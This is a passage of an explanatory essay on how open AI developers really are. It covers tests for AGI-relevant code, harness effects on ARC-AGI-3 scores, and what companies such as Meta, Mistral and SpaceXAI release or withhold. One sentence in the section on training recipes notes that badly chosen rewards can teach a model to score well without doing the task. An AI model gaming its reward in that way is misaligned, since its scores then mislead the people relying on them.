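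Their main answer to anyone who disagrees is that readers can examine the evidence and reclassify the projects. This works well for a project such as CommAI, where a reader can follow the link to one repository and decide whether a training environment should count. It works less well for most of the others. Of the 33 open entries, 31 give only links, with no comment on the code. Of the 34 closed entries, 28 contain just the word "no", so a reader can't tell whether the authors searched GitHub for these projects, looked only at their websites, or found some code and rejected it. AERA, an Icelandic academic project with published research, and Microsoft Research AI, which has more than 100 researchers, are both classified as closed without explanation.

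A fuller check is still possible. The paper notes that many of the websites it cites are saved in the Internet Archive, so two people could classify a sample of projects from pages saved in 2020 and calculate kappa. They would first need to agree on whether a parent company's code counts, whether registration makes a project restricted, and what makes code relevant to AGI. The last of these is much harder to write down as a rule.

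## What makes a piece of code relevant to AGI?

Fitzgerald and colleagues left the meaning of "AGI-relevant" to whoever classified a project. One careful reader might count any program that an AGI developer uses, while another might count only code that outsiders couldn't easily get elsewhere. Four tests make this kind of disagreement easier to locate:

1. Function: what would the system lose if its developer deleted the code?
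2. Theory: which account of how people will build AGI has to be right for the code to matter?
3. Replacement: how easily could an outsider find or write a substitute?
4. Effect: how much time or money would the code save an outsider who wanted to build a comparable system?

The table below applies them to six kinds of software. A deep-learning framework, such as PyTorch, supplies the standard operations for building and training neural networks. A game environment does the same job as Facebook's CommAI-env, with games as the tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A GPU routine performs one calculation quickly on the graphics chips that developers use for training. A reinforcement learning recipe specifies the tasks, rewards and settings for training by trial and error, in which a program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The last kind is the harness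 around a model.

| Item | Function | Theory | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning framework | Builds and trains the network | AGI will come from neural networks | Easy, since good ones are free | Small, since outsiders already have one |
| Game environment | Provides practice or a test | AGI will come from learning in varied settings | Easy for one game, hard for thousands | Depends on number and variety |
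| Benchmark | Measures the system | The tasks capture general ability | Tasks are easy to write, trusted results less so | Indirect: shows developers what to improve |
| Fast GPU routine | Speeds up one calculation | AGI will need that calculation | Takes specialists or a capable AI agent | Grows with the outsider's budget, up to a limit |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | Shapes what the model learns | AGI will come from models trained this way | May take many expensive experiments | Possibly very large |
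| Agent harness | Manages memory, tools and steps | AGI will be a model working inside such software | Several groups have built strong ones | Large for anyone who lacks one |

### What the code does, and who thinks it matters

The function test seems the most objective of the four, because a programmer can delete a file and see what breaks, but it counts too much code as relevant to AGI. A language-model developer's system would stop working without an operating system or a file-copying program, and hardly anyone would call those AGI code.

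Whether code is relevant to AGI also depends on how the developer uses it. A benchmark used only for testing doesn't change how the model works, but the same files help produce the model if the developer rewards it during training for solving the benchmark's tasks. CommAI-env was suitable for both training and testing. A reader who has only the repository can't tell which use mattered to the developer.

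A reinforcement-learning recipe does even worse on a simple deletion test, because the model would still run if the developer deleted the recipe after training. The function test therefore has to cover the whole process of building the system, not only the finished product.

The theory test excludes the operating system, since no theory of AGI gives it a special place, but people who hold different theories will get different results. For someone who expects AGI to come from a symbolic architecture such as Soar, the procedure for choosing between operators is central and a GPU routine for neural networks is irrelevant. A language-model developer would probably say the reverse. Benchmarks depend on a theory too. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The puzzles and games in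 these benchmarks are good evidence about AGI only if learning them draws on the same ability as learning a profession or a language.

A survey could state which theory of AGI each classification assumes. A project might be classified as "open, if AGI comes from neural networks" and "closed, if it comes from symbolic reasoning". Each project would then have several classes, which is less convenient than one but would show readers where the disagreement lies.

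### Where the tests conflict

A deep-learning framework does well on the function test. Developers use it for nearly everything, and they couldn't train a modern network without it or something similar. It does badly on the replacement and effect tests because anyone can already download one. If an AGI company publishes its own framework, outsiders gain only its improvement over PyTorch, which may be slight.

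A training recipe can be the opposite. It may be only a few hundred lines long, much of it settings such as how many times the model attempts each problem, what earns a reward, and how far one update may change the weights. Anyone with the file can copy these settings in minutes, but a team without it may have to find them by experiment, and each failed experiment can use up a long training run. Badly chosen rewards can also teach the model to score well without doing the task. If a company published its framework but kept its recipe private, someone surveying downloadable AI code would still find plenty of it.

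The replacement and effect tests can conflict with each other as well. An outsider who lacks a component can either write a substitute or manage without it, and will normally choose whichever costs less. The saving from a release is therefore

saving = the smaller of (cost of a substitute, cost of going without)

Suppose a GPU routine would cost $2 million to write and would cut the cost of training by 5%. A university group with a $10 million training budget would not write it, because it would save only $500,000, so a release would save the group that $500,000. A company that spends $1 billion on training would write the routine to save $50 million, so a release would save it the $2 million cost of writing it. The routine is equally hard for both to replace, but its release would save the company four times as much money and the university a much larger share of its budget.

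How hard a piece of code is to replace also changes over time. NVIDIA, the chip maker, built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a harness that lets a language model work on a programming problem for days. NVIDIA used it to improve a routine for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. Over seven days, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The best ran up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a publicly available routine, and up to 3.5% faster than the one in NVIDIA's own library. The agent then adapted its work to a different form of attention in about 30 minutes. NVIDIA was reporting on its own agent and its own chips, so others may not do as well. Still, fast GPU routines used to require scarce specialists, and someone who classified code by the replacement test might have to revise a judgement after only a year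 or two.

### Ninety per cent of the lines, two per cent of the cost

Even if everyone agreed on which code was relevant, they would still need a way to measure how much of it a developer had published. The simplest measure is the number of lines. Suppose a developer publishes 900,000 of its system's 1,000,000 lines, including the framework, the user interface, the tests and the documentation tools. A competent team could replace the published part for $10 million, while replacing the whole system would cost $500 million. The system is then 90% open by lines but 2% open by replacement cost.

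The two figures differ so much because the 100,000 withheld lines cost an average of $4,900 each to replace, compared with about $11 for each published line. Most of the $490 million pays for experiments to find out what the withheld lines should contain, including experiments that fail.

Cost is the better guide to how much work a release saves, but it can mislead, because someone who receives 2% of the system is 2% of the way to having it only if the parts are useful separately. Suppose the published programs prepare data in a format that only the withheld training code can read. An outsider who writes new training code will probably write new data programs to match, and may save nothing. But a rival that has already rebuilt everything else gets a complete system from the same release.

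The developer could instead publish the $490 million part and keep the $10 million part. Its system would be 98% open by cost, but nobody else could run it without spending $10 million to reproduce the rest. A large company would probably pay that immediately, but most university groups couldn't.

Replacement costs also overlap. Published code for running a model may reveal the design of its network, which makes the training code cheaper to rebuild. The withheld part then costs less than $490 million to replace, and the original percentages are out of date as soon as the code is released.

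The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide value among parts that need each other. It averages how much each part adds over every order in which the parts could be assembled. If the published and withheld parts are worthless separately and worth $500 million together, whichever is added second adds the full $500 million. Each part comes second in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of $250 million. The developer has therefore published 90% of the system by lines of code, 2% by cost, or 50% by Shapley value. The number of lines indicates how much there is to read, the cost share indicates how much money the release might save someone rebuilding the system, and the Shapley value indicates how much the system needs the published part. A single percentage is of little use unless the developer says which of these it measures.

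### Is the software around a model peripheral?

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that the harness in a language-model project does more than pass text to and from the model. This makes the harness a candidate for the decisive part of the project, alongside the more obvious candidates, the training recipe and the weights.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. ARC Prize tests commercial models on an unpublished "semi-private" set of games, although these games pass through the model providers' servers.

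In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The two scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, so the fairest comparisons are within each row of this table.

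| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so small differences may be due to chance. Chance may partly explain why the model did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none, but it is much less likely to explain the gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness, which appears in all six rows.

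The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. A game can last for hundreds of moves, and a language model keeps nothing between requests unless the surrounding software supplies it again. The Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, carries over notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier requests, in a form the testers can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

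OpenAI had already described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text.

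Neither experiment shows which of the two changes mattered more. Without reasoning effort, Astra's results rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting does switch off private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had little of it to keep, and most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation.

### More experiments with the same model

Other companies have changed the harness much more drastically. In July, ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). NVIDIA then connected the model to AVO and completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, scoring 100%. AVO stores earlier results and reasoning outside the model's context, and a supervising program redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA had developed these features for programming and changed only the tools and the evaluation method for the games.

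The difference between 30% and 100% does not measure what AVO contributed, because NVIDIA used the public games, ARC Prize used the semi-private ones, and the reasoning settings differed. NVIDIA warns against treating the figures as a controlled comparison. NVIDIA also took ideas for its game interface from VISTA, another harness, which had completed the same 183 levels with Claude Opus 5. AVO needed 6,624 actions, compared with 7,542 for VISTA.

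Agno, which makes software for building agents, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on the public games in a run it labelled "cold", presumably because the agent had no material from earlier attempts. Two of its three "warm" runs reached 100%, but the third scored 94.81%, slightly below the cold run. Strands Agents, which also makes agent software, claimed 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. Both companies were reporting on their own products. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games now range from 13.3% to 100% depending on the software around it, a wider difference than between many successive models.

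Adding software around a language model does not always improve results. One winning entry in an ARC-AGI-3 competition included such software, but ARC Prize (2026) noted that the entry's top-scoring run had all of it switched off.

A harness can also contain a person's solution to the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a handmade harness, scored 97.1% in a known game environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently held strategies for the known game that were useless elsewhere. Publishing it would help people win that game, but they would learn very little from it about how to build a general system.

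The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. The Provider Adapter meets this standard because it relies on documented features that any developer can call, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. AVO is harder to classify because its memory and supervisor are general, but NVIDIA designed the interface to the games with knowledge of how they worked.

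### Why the harness doesn't supply the ability by itself

The Provider Adapter saves what the model has worked out and gives it back later, but it contains no knowledge of how to play the games. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into compact symbolic notes containing the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and an ordered list of moves. Saving a model's work helps only if the work is good, because a harness could also store a weaker model's mistaken rules.

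Scores also vary between models run in the same harness. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and Astra 62.7%. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW, which had also printed this comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% and 7.8%.

The newer model was also far ahead when both models had better memory. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private ones. Some of this gap may come from the games, because ARC Prize considers the public set harder. But the gap is nearly 60 points, and ARC Prize treats a submission's scores on the two sets as consistent only if they are within 15 points of each other.

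GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect scores in Agno's harness, however, suggest that the older model already had much of the ability these games require and that simpler harnesses failed to bring it out. The model and the harness are another pair of components that depend on each other, so Astra's 99.9% can't be divided between them. A perfect score is also weaker evidence about AGI than it sounds, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

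The harness nonetheless passes the function test easily, since a release would greatly help an outsider who has a strong model but no good harness. It does worse on the replacement test. Within about two months of ARC Prize's July result for Claude Opus 5, at least two other groups had built software with which the same model completed every public level. Strong models can also write some of the software. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards as it encountered them. A company that withholds its harness may therefore delay competitors less than one that withholds its weights or training recipe, although harnesses for months of unsupervised work could be much harder to copy than those for short games.

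The Provider Adapter would be awkward to classify in a survey, because much of what makes it effective isn't in the public code. ARC Prize publishes its testing software as open source, so anyone can read how it calls Astra. According to OpenAI's description of its interface, a developer keeps the model's reasoning by sending the identifier of the previous response, and turns on compaction with a setting. The programs that store the reasoning and compact the conversation run on OpenAI's own systems. A reader of the public code can see which features were on and can pay to use them, but can't inspect those programs or run them with another company's model.

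## What do leading developers release and keep back now?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all publish some software or models, but each offers its strongest model only as a service, which customers can use but can't download. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives November scores for three of these models on the Intelligence Index, a general comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Mistral, a French company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, let people download their leading models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also publishes the data and programs behind its OLMo models.

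The table shows what leading developers released and kept back as of November 2026. "No" in the two training columns means that we found no release complete enough to retrain a model, which is weaker evidence than a statement from the developer.

| Developer | Tools and harness | Inference code | Weights | Training code | Training data | Strongest current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex command-line agent | For gpt-oss | gpt-oss (August 2025), Apache 2.0 licence | No | No | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), closed |
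| Google DeepMind | JAX, a framework for numerical computing | For Gemma | Gemma, a family of smaller models | General tools only | No | Gemini 4 Carbon (autumn 2026), closed |
| Anthropic | Model Context Protocol | No | None | No | No | Claude Fable 5.2 (autumn 2026), closed |
| Meta | Fast GPU routines | For its open Muse models | Muse Glimmer (August 2026); Muse Spark Open (October 2026), Meta's own licence | No | No | Muse Wonder series, closed |
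| SpaceXAI | Grok Build (July 2026), Apache 2.0 | For Grok-1 | Grok-1 (2024), Apache 2.0; Grok 2 (August 2025), xAI's own licence | No | No | Grok 4.7 (September 2026), closed |
| DeepSeek | Computing libraries | Yes | Main models, permissive licences | No, but papers describe methods | No | V4 series (2026), weights open |
| Mistral | Vibe coding agent | Yes | Large 4 (October 2026), modified MIT licence | No | No | Large 4, weights open |
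| Ai2 | Evaluation tools | Yes | OLMo series | Yes | Yes | OLMo series, fully open |

Most of these developers publish tools for a closed model, publish a model weaker than their best, or publish weights without the means to train them. SpaceXAI does all three.

### Open tools around a closed model

SpaceXAI published the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, on 15 July 2026. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) lists the contents as the agent's main loop, its tools, its screen display and a system for adding extensions. The loop assembles the text that goes to the model, interprets the reply and runs any tool the model calls. The tools read, search and edit code and run commands.

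When a programmer asks the agent to repair a failing test, the loop sends the request to the model along with some context. The model may reply with an instruction to open a file. If so, the loop opens it and sends back the contents. This continues until the model proposes an edit. Anyone with the source code can follow and rewrite every step except the one in which the model generates its replies.

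Users can compile Grok Build and connect it to a model other than Grok on their own computer, so it is much more useful to outsiders than a client library that doesn't work without its owner's servers. The ARC-AGI-3 results also suggest that a good harness can be very valuable. But SpaceXAI has not published the weights of Grok 4.7, which Deutscher (2026) reported on in September in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Programmers have to pay to use Grok Build with that model, and they can't learn from the harness why the model chose one edit over another.

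SpaceXAI's other public code follows the same pattern. The company had nine public repositories on GitHub in September 2026. Three are for Grok Build and its plug-ins, including one that lets users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, hand tasks to Grok Build. Another three help programmers use the company's API. The last three contain the prompts for the company's chatbot, the algorithm that ranks posts on the social network X, and Grok-1, an early model whose repository was last updated in August 2024. None of the repository descriptions mentions training code for a current Grok model. Under the rule in the 2020 survey of AGI projects, either Grok Build or Grok-1 would be enough for the company to count as open.

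SpaceXAI doesn't accept external contributions to Grok Build, according to the instructions included with the code, though outsiders can change their own copies. This is compatible with the Open Source Definition, which doesn't require developers to accept changes from others.

SpaceXAI said that publishing the code was the most direct way to build a robust and reliable harness, and that extension developers could use it as a reference. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) reports that users had discovered the day before that running the tool in a directory could upload the whole directory to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded a password database, private documents and the keys used to log in to other computers. Elon Musk, who runs the company, promised to delete all the uploaded data, and the company disabled the feature.

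Willison presumes that SpaceXAI opened the code to regain its users' trust. In a statement he quotes, the company presents the open-source harness, the deletion of stored data and a change in the default settings as a way of offering "complete user privacy". This partly supports his explanation, because the company gives privacy as a reason. That it also wanted to repair a damaged reputation is an inference, though a likely one given the timing.

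The release lets users check what the program sends from their computers, but not whether the company deleted the files it already had, because they can't inspect its servers. Anyone who uses Grok Build with SpaceXAI's own models must still send the company whatever text the model needs to read.

Anthropic has opened its Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to connect to outside tools and data. Developers who support MCP can use connections that other people have already built. Grok Build, made by Anthropic's direct competitor SpaceXAI, supports it. Anthropic gets more tools that work with Claude, without releasing anything that would let SpaceXAI run or copy Claude.

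### A weaker model open, the strongest closed

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and other long tasks, on 15 October 2026, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026). Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models available only through its API.

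Two months earlier, Meta's newest open-weight release had been Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Meta has therefore raised the level of capability it releases openly. Muse Spark was closed in September, but a version of it was available to download in November. If Meta continues in this way, it will keep back only its newest and strongest models, so "closed" will not refer to any fixed level of ability.

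The downloadable version differs slightly from the one Meta had been running. It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta gave it further safety training because outsiders can use it without the controls on Meta's own services. Some of what researchers learn from studying the weights may therefore not apply to the hosted model.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that some of its layers are divided into many smaller networks ("experts"), only a few of which run at a time. In each of these layers, the model selects eight of 256 experts. This reduces computation but not memory use, since the model may use any of the experts for the next piece of text.

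Meta says the model can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 1,632 gigabytes, more than the computers' combined 1,024. It fits only if someone first compresses the weights to about one byte each, which reduces the total to 816 gigabytes. Downloading the model is free, but running it this way requires two expensive computers and some technical skill.

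Meta also published fast GPU routines for SGLang, a public program for running language models. It claimed that individual routines ran 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast, but the whole system was only 3% faster on one of the AMD chips it tested. Evidently the routines with large gains took up little of the total running time on that chip.

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from an American company. Some Chinese open-weight models are stronger in at least one respect. On a programming test in Meta's results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 85. Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

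The licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the model through an API if the company and its affiliates had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past 12 months, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Developers of any size may use the model to train smaller models. The revenue limit conflicts with the Open Source Definition's ban on discrimination, but Meta accurately describes the model as open-weight.

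OpenAI's gpt-oss has a more permissive licence but is a much smaller model. The Vanguard's *OpenAI GPT OSS Open Model Release Marks Major Shift* describes two versions, with 120 billion and 20 billion weights, both under Apache 2.0. The larger runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and performed about as well at release as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models. OpenAI trained both versions on text with a focus on science, mathematics and programming, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the data covered but can't examine it.

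By November 2026, more than a year after gpt-oss appeared, OpenAI was charging API customers $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 per million it produced. OpenAI loses little Astra revenue when people run gpt-oss themselves, but it would probably lose a lot if other companies could host Astra and undercut its prices. Google similarly offers its Gemma models for download and keeps Gemini closed.

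### Open weights without the training process

Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. It had released a preview through its API on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has about a trillion weights and uses roughly 52 billion (5%) of them at a time. All the examples in its documentation run it on eight GPUs, so it is aimed at organisations with servers rather than people with home computers.

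Customers who worry about depending on a foreign cloud service get most of what they need from this. They can keep their data in their own building, adapt the model to their work and continue using it if Mistral raises its prices. They can't see how Mistral chose and filtered its data, or repeat the training. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, which covers the company's previous flagship, says that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips. That gives an idea of the scale, but not enough information for another developer to reproduce the training.

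The unpublished training recipe probably matters more than it used to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks. The published weights contain the results of this work but don't reveal which tasks, rewards and settings produced them, so people who download Large 4 get a strong model without learning how to make its successor.

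Developers who withhold the training process differ in how much they explain about it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and described its training methods but did not disclose the data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) found that SpaceXAI had released the model's weights but no training code, paper, or information about the data or hardware. The documentation covered only how to use the model. Both models are open-weight, but another laboratory could learn far more about training from DeepSeek's release.

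Suppose a researcher suspects that a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. The researcher can search OLMo's dataset for the questions, but with Large 4 can only look for indirect signs, such as a lower score when the questions are reworded. A lower score would suggest that the model had seen the original questions, but the new wording might simply be harder to understand.

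Mistral's licences have also become more restrictive for its largest models. The company released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone host the model commercially. In March, *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced the same licence for a smaller model. heise's *Mistral AI* reports that Mistral Medium 3.5 came with a modified MIT licence. Large 4 also has a modified MIT licence. Companies can fine-tune Large 4 and use it in their own businesses, but they need a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a service.

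Meta and Mistral both restrict the sale of access to their models, although Meta exempts smaller companies. Presumably this is because cloud companies could otherwise compete with the developer's own service without having paid for the training, though neither gives this reason in the reports of their licences. DeepSeek's permissive licences let anyone host its models, so it has accepted that risk.

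Even Mistral does not release all of its top-range models. Only selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, have access to a version specialised for cybersecurity, which is closer to what the AGI surveys called restricted. Outsiders can download the general model. Mistral says this model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but acknowledges that it could make real attacks easier.

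### Why they release some parts and not others

Companies usually explain why they release something but say much less about why they keep the rest back. In an early example, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), Meta said that access to the most advanced AI creates opportunities for everyone, and that it hoped sharing its research would inspire others to build on it. Yet it released only "key components" of Chameleon, a model for text and images, under a research-only licence, and put a similar restriction on a set of code-completion models. Meta's reasons for openness would have applied equally to the missing components and to commercial users.

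The next table separates the reasons that developers gave from those that other people have inferred.

| Reason | Stated by a developer | Inferred by others |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Mistral AI wants to help developers and put AI "in people's hands" | Financial Express thinks Meta uses open weights to attract developers |
| Competition | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that a few companies should not control advanced AI | Mint sees the release as a way for Meta to challenge Chinese developers, OpenAI and Anthropic |
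| Safety | Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training and tested it against release criteria | Safety concerns may also justify secrecy that protects revenue |
| Trust | SpaceXAI linked its open harness to privacy | Willison presumes it wanted to win back users |
| Shared standards | SpaceXAI offered its code as a reference for extension writers | Smith and colleagues argue that shared tools can strengthen the companies behind them |
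| Recruitment | None found | Researchers may prefer employers that let them publish |

Safety is the hardest of these to assess. Meta said Muse Spark Open had passed release criteria based on the company's safety framework. This implies that Meta would withhold a model that failed, but the reports don't show whether Muse Wonder failed or whether Meta ever considered releasing it. Without published test results for Wonder, outsiders can't judge whether Meta withheld it for safety. Commercial reasons explain the decision just as well, because Meta would presumably want to sell access to its best model whatever the tests showed.

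Safety and profit can also be reasons for the same decision. A company may sincerely believe that its strongest model is too dangerous to release and also make most of its money from that model. Cases where the two conflict would be better evidence of a company's motives, such as a company withholding a model it couldn't sell, or releasing a profitable one because it was safe. Mistral Large 4 comes fairly close to the second case because Mistral released the weights of its flagship, but the licence protects much of the revenue it might have lost.

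Recruitment is a plausible motive for releasing models, since many researchers care about publishing. But a company could satisfy them with papers and minor tools, so recruitment would not explain why Meta or Mistral published entire models.

### Is partial openness just good marketing?

Critics use the term "open-washing" for presenting a system as open while withholding what outsiders need to examine or reuse it. According to Smith and colleagues, companies that do this gain a better reputation with customers and regulators, and can also spread their own tools and standards without giving up control of the most valuable parts.

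PyTorch, which came from Meta, shows how a company could benefit from releasing a software framework. Free software attracts students and researchers, who write more software to go with it. Chip makers then make sure it runs well on their products, and new employees arrive knowing how to use it. The framework's owner can influence how the field designs and tests models, even if the owner publishes none. Smith and colleagues see this as a form of power over what other people build.

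They identify a real incentive but don't measure how large its effect is. The paper's new evidence comes from a workshop on the future of open AI, but they support these claims mostly with earlier scholarship. It would take a different kind of study to show that a particular release had increased a company's market share or changed a regulator's decision.

Smith and colleagues also point out that open models let people test ideas quickly, make it easier for new developers to start, and allow outside scrutiny. They add that companies concentrate power further when they offer models only through an API. If partial release weren't an option, many of these companies would probably release nothing. A hospital that runs Mistral Large 4 on its own servers has more control over its patients' data than one that has to use a closed model, whatever Mistral's motives were.

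Whether a release amounts to open-washing depends largely on how the company describes it. Musk called Grok 2.5 "open source" when his company published the weights in August 2025. The European index, which lists what appears to be the same release under the name Grok 2, found no training code, and one engineer described the licence as having "some anti-competitive terms". The charge of open-washing seems fair for Grok 2.5. It doesn't fit Muse Spark Open, which Meta called open-weight, or Grok Build, for which Musk's company published complete, usable software under an ordinary open-source licence and said that it was opening the harness.

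A useful way to judge how much control a developer has given up is to ask what would still work if it stopped cooperating. Copies of gpt-oss and Grok Build would still work, and their licences would let people improve and redistribute them. Muse Spark Open would also run, but a large cloud company without an agreement could not legally start selling access to it. Programs for connecting to SpaceXAI's API would be useless if the company turned the API off. All of these releases may help the developer's business, but they give outsiders very different amounts of independence.

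Smith and colleagues observe that fully open projects such as Ai2's typically get less attention and use than large corporate models, which weakens the idea that openness alone is powerful marketing. Most people who choose a model probably care more about how well it works than whether they could retrain it. Companies therefore lose few customers by withholding their training data, and market pressure is unlikely to make them publish it.

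Motives still help predict what a company will do next. A company that publishes models to win users from its competitors may stop once it has enough users, then start again if it falls behind. OpenAI has changed direction twice on whether to publish its models.

### OpenAI's promises, and Musk's

When OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, including code. This created an expectation of openness but set no rule about what the organisation would release. Researchers could publish papers, as encouraged, while OpenAI kept its models private.

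OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, then released no more open-weight language models for about six years. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* (2025), it made its models proprietary after Microsoft invested $1 billion. The timing suggests that the investment mattered, but there may have been other causes. OpenAI's models were also becoming more capable and more expensive to train, which would have strengthened both the safety and the commercial arguments for keeping them private.

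In the spring of 2025, OpenAI announced that it would release another open language model and asked developers, researchers and the public how to make it most useful. PYMNTS linked the decision to the growing popularity of open models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. OpenAI then released gpt-oss, partly returning to its earlier practice of releasing open models, but it did not change its policy of keeping its strongest models closed.

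Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later became a competitor, sued the company in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. He sought $150 billion in damages, the removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the reversal of its 2025 restructuring. A nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected his claims in May 2026 after less than two hours of deliberation. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the verdict was advisory, leaving the final decision to the judge, who accepted it immediately.

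The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Since he filed in 2024, the main question was whether he should have known about the alleged wrongs by 2021 for the first claim and by 2022 for the second. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI argued that he had been close enough to its early work to know much sooner.

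The case therefore did not establish whether OpenAI had made a binding promise to share its code or models, or whether it had broken one. Musk was right that the jury had not ruled on the merits, though this doesn't mean he would have won on them. Even a ruling for him might not have settled the question of openness, because being a charity or a for-profit company doesn't determine whether a developer publishes its software. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and no decision appears to have been reported by late November 2026.

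It is also hard to hold Musk to his own promises. When xAI released Grok 2.5 in August 2025, he said that Grok 3 would be open source in about six months. In February 2026, near the end of that period, he answered "Yes" when asked on X whether xAI would release it openly, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI's GitHub account still had no repository for Grok 3 in September, but the model may have been released elsewhere, since xAI had published the Grok 2 weights on Hugging Face.

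Mistral's promise about Large 4 was much easier to check than Musk's or OpenAI's because it specified the weights and set a deadline at the end of October. "Open source" in Musk's promise could mean the weights, the training code or both, and "about 6 months" left the date uncertain. OpenAI's founding announcement had neither a deadline nor a list of what it would publish.

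## Can outsiders rebuild what was kept back?

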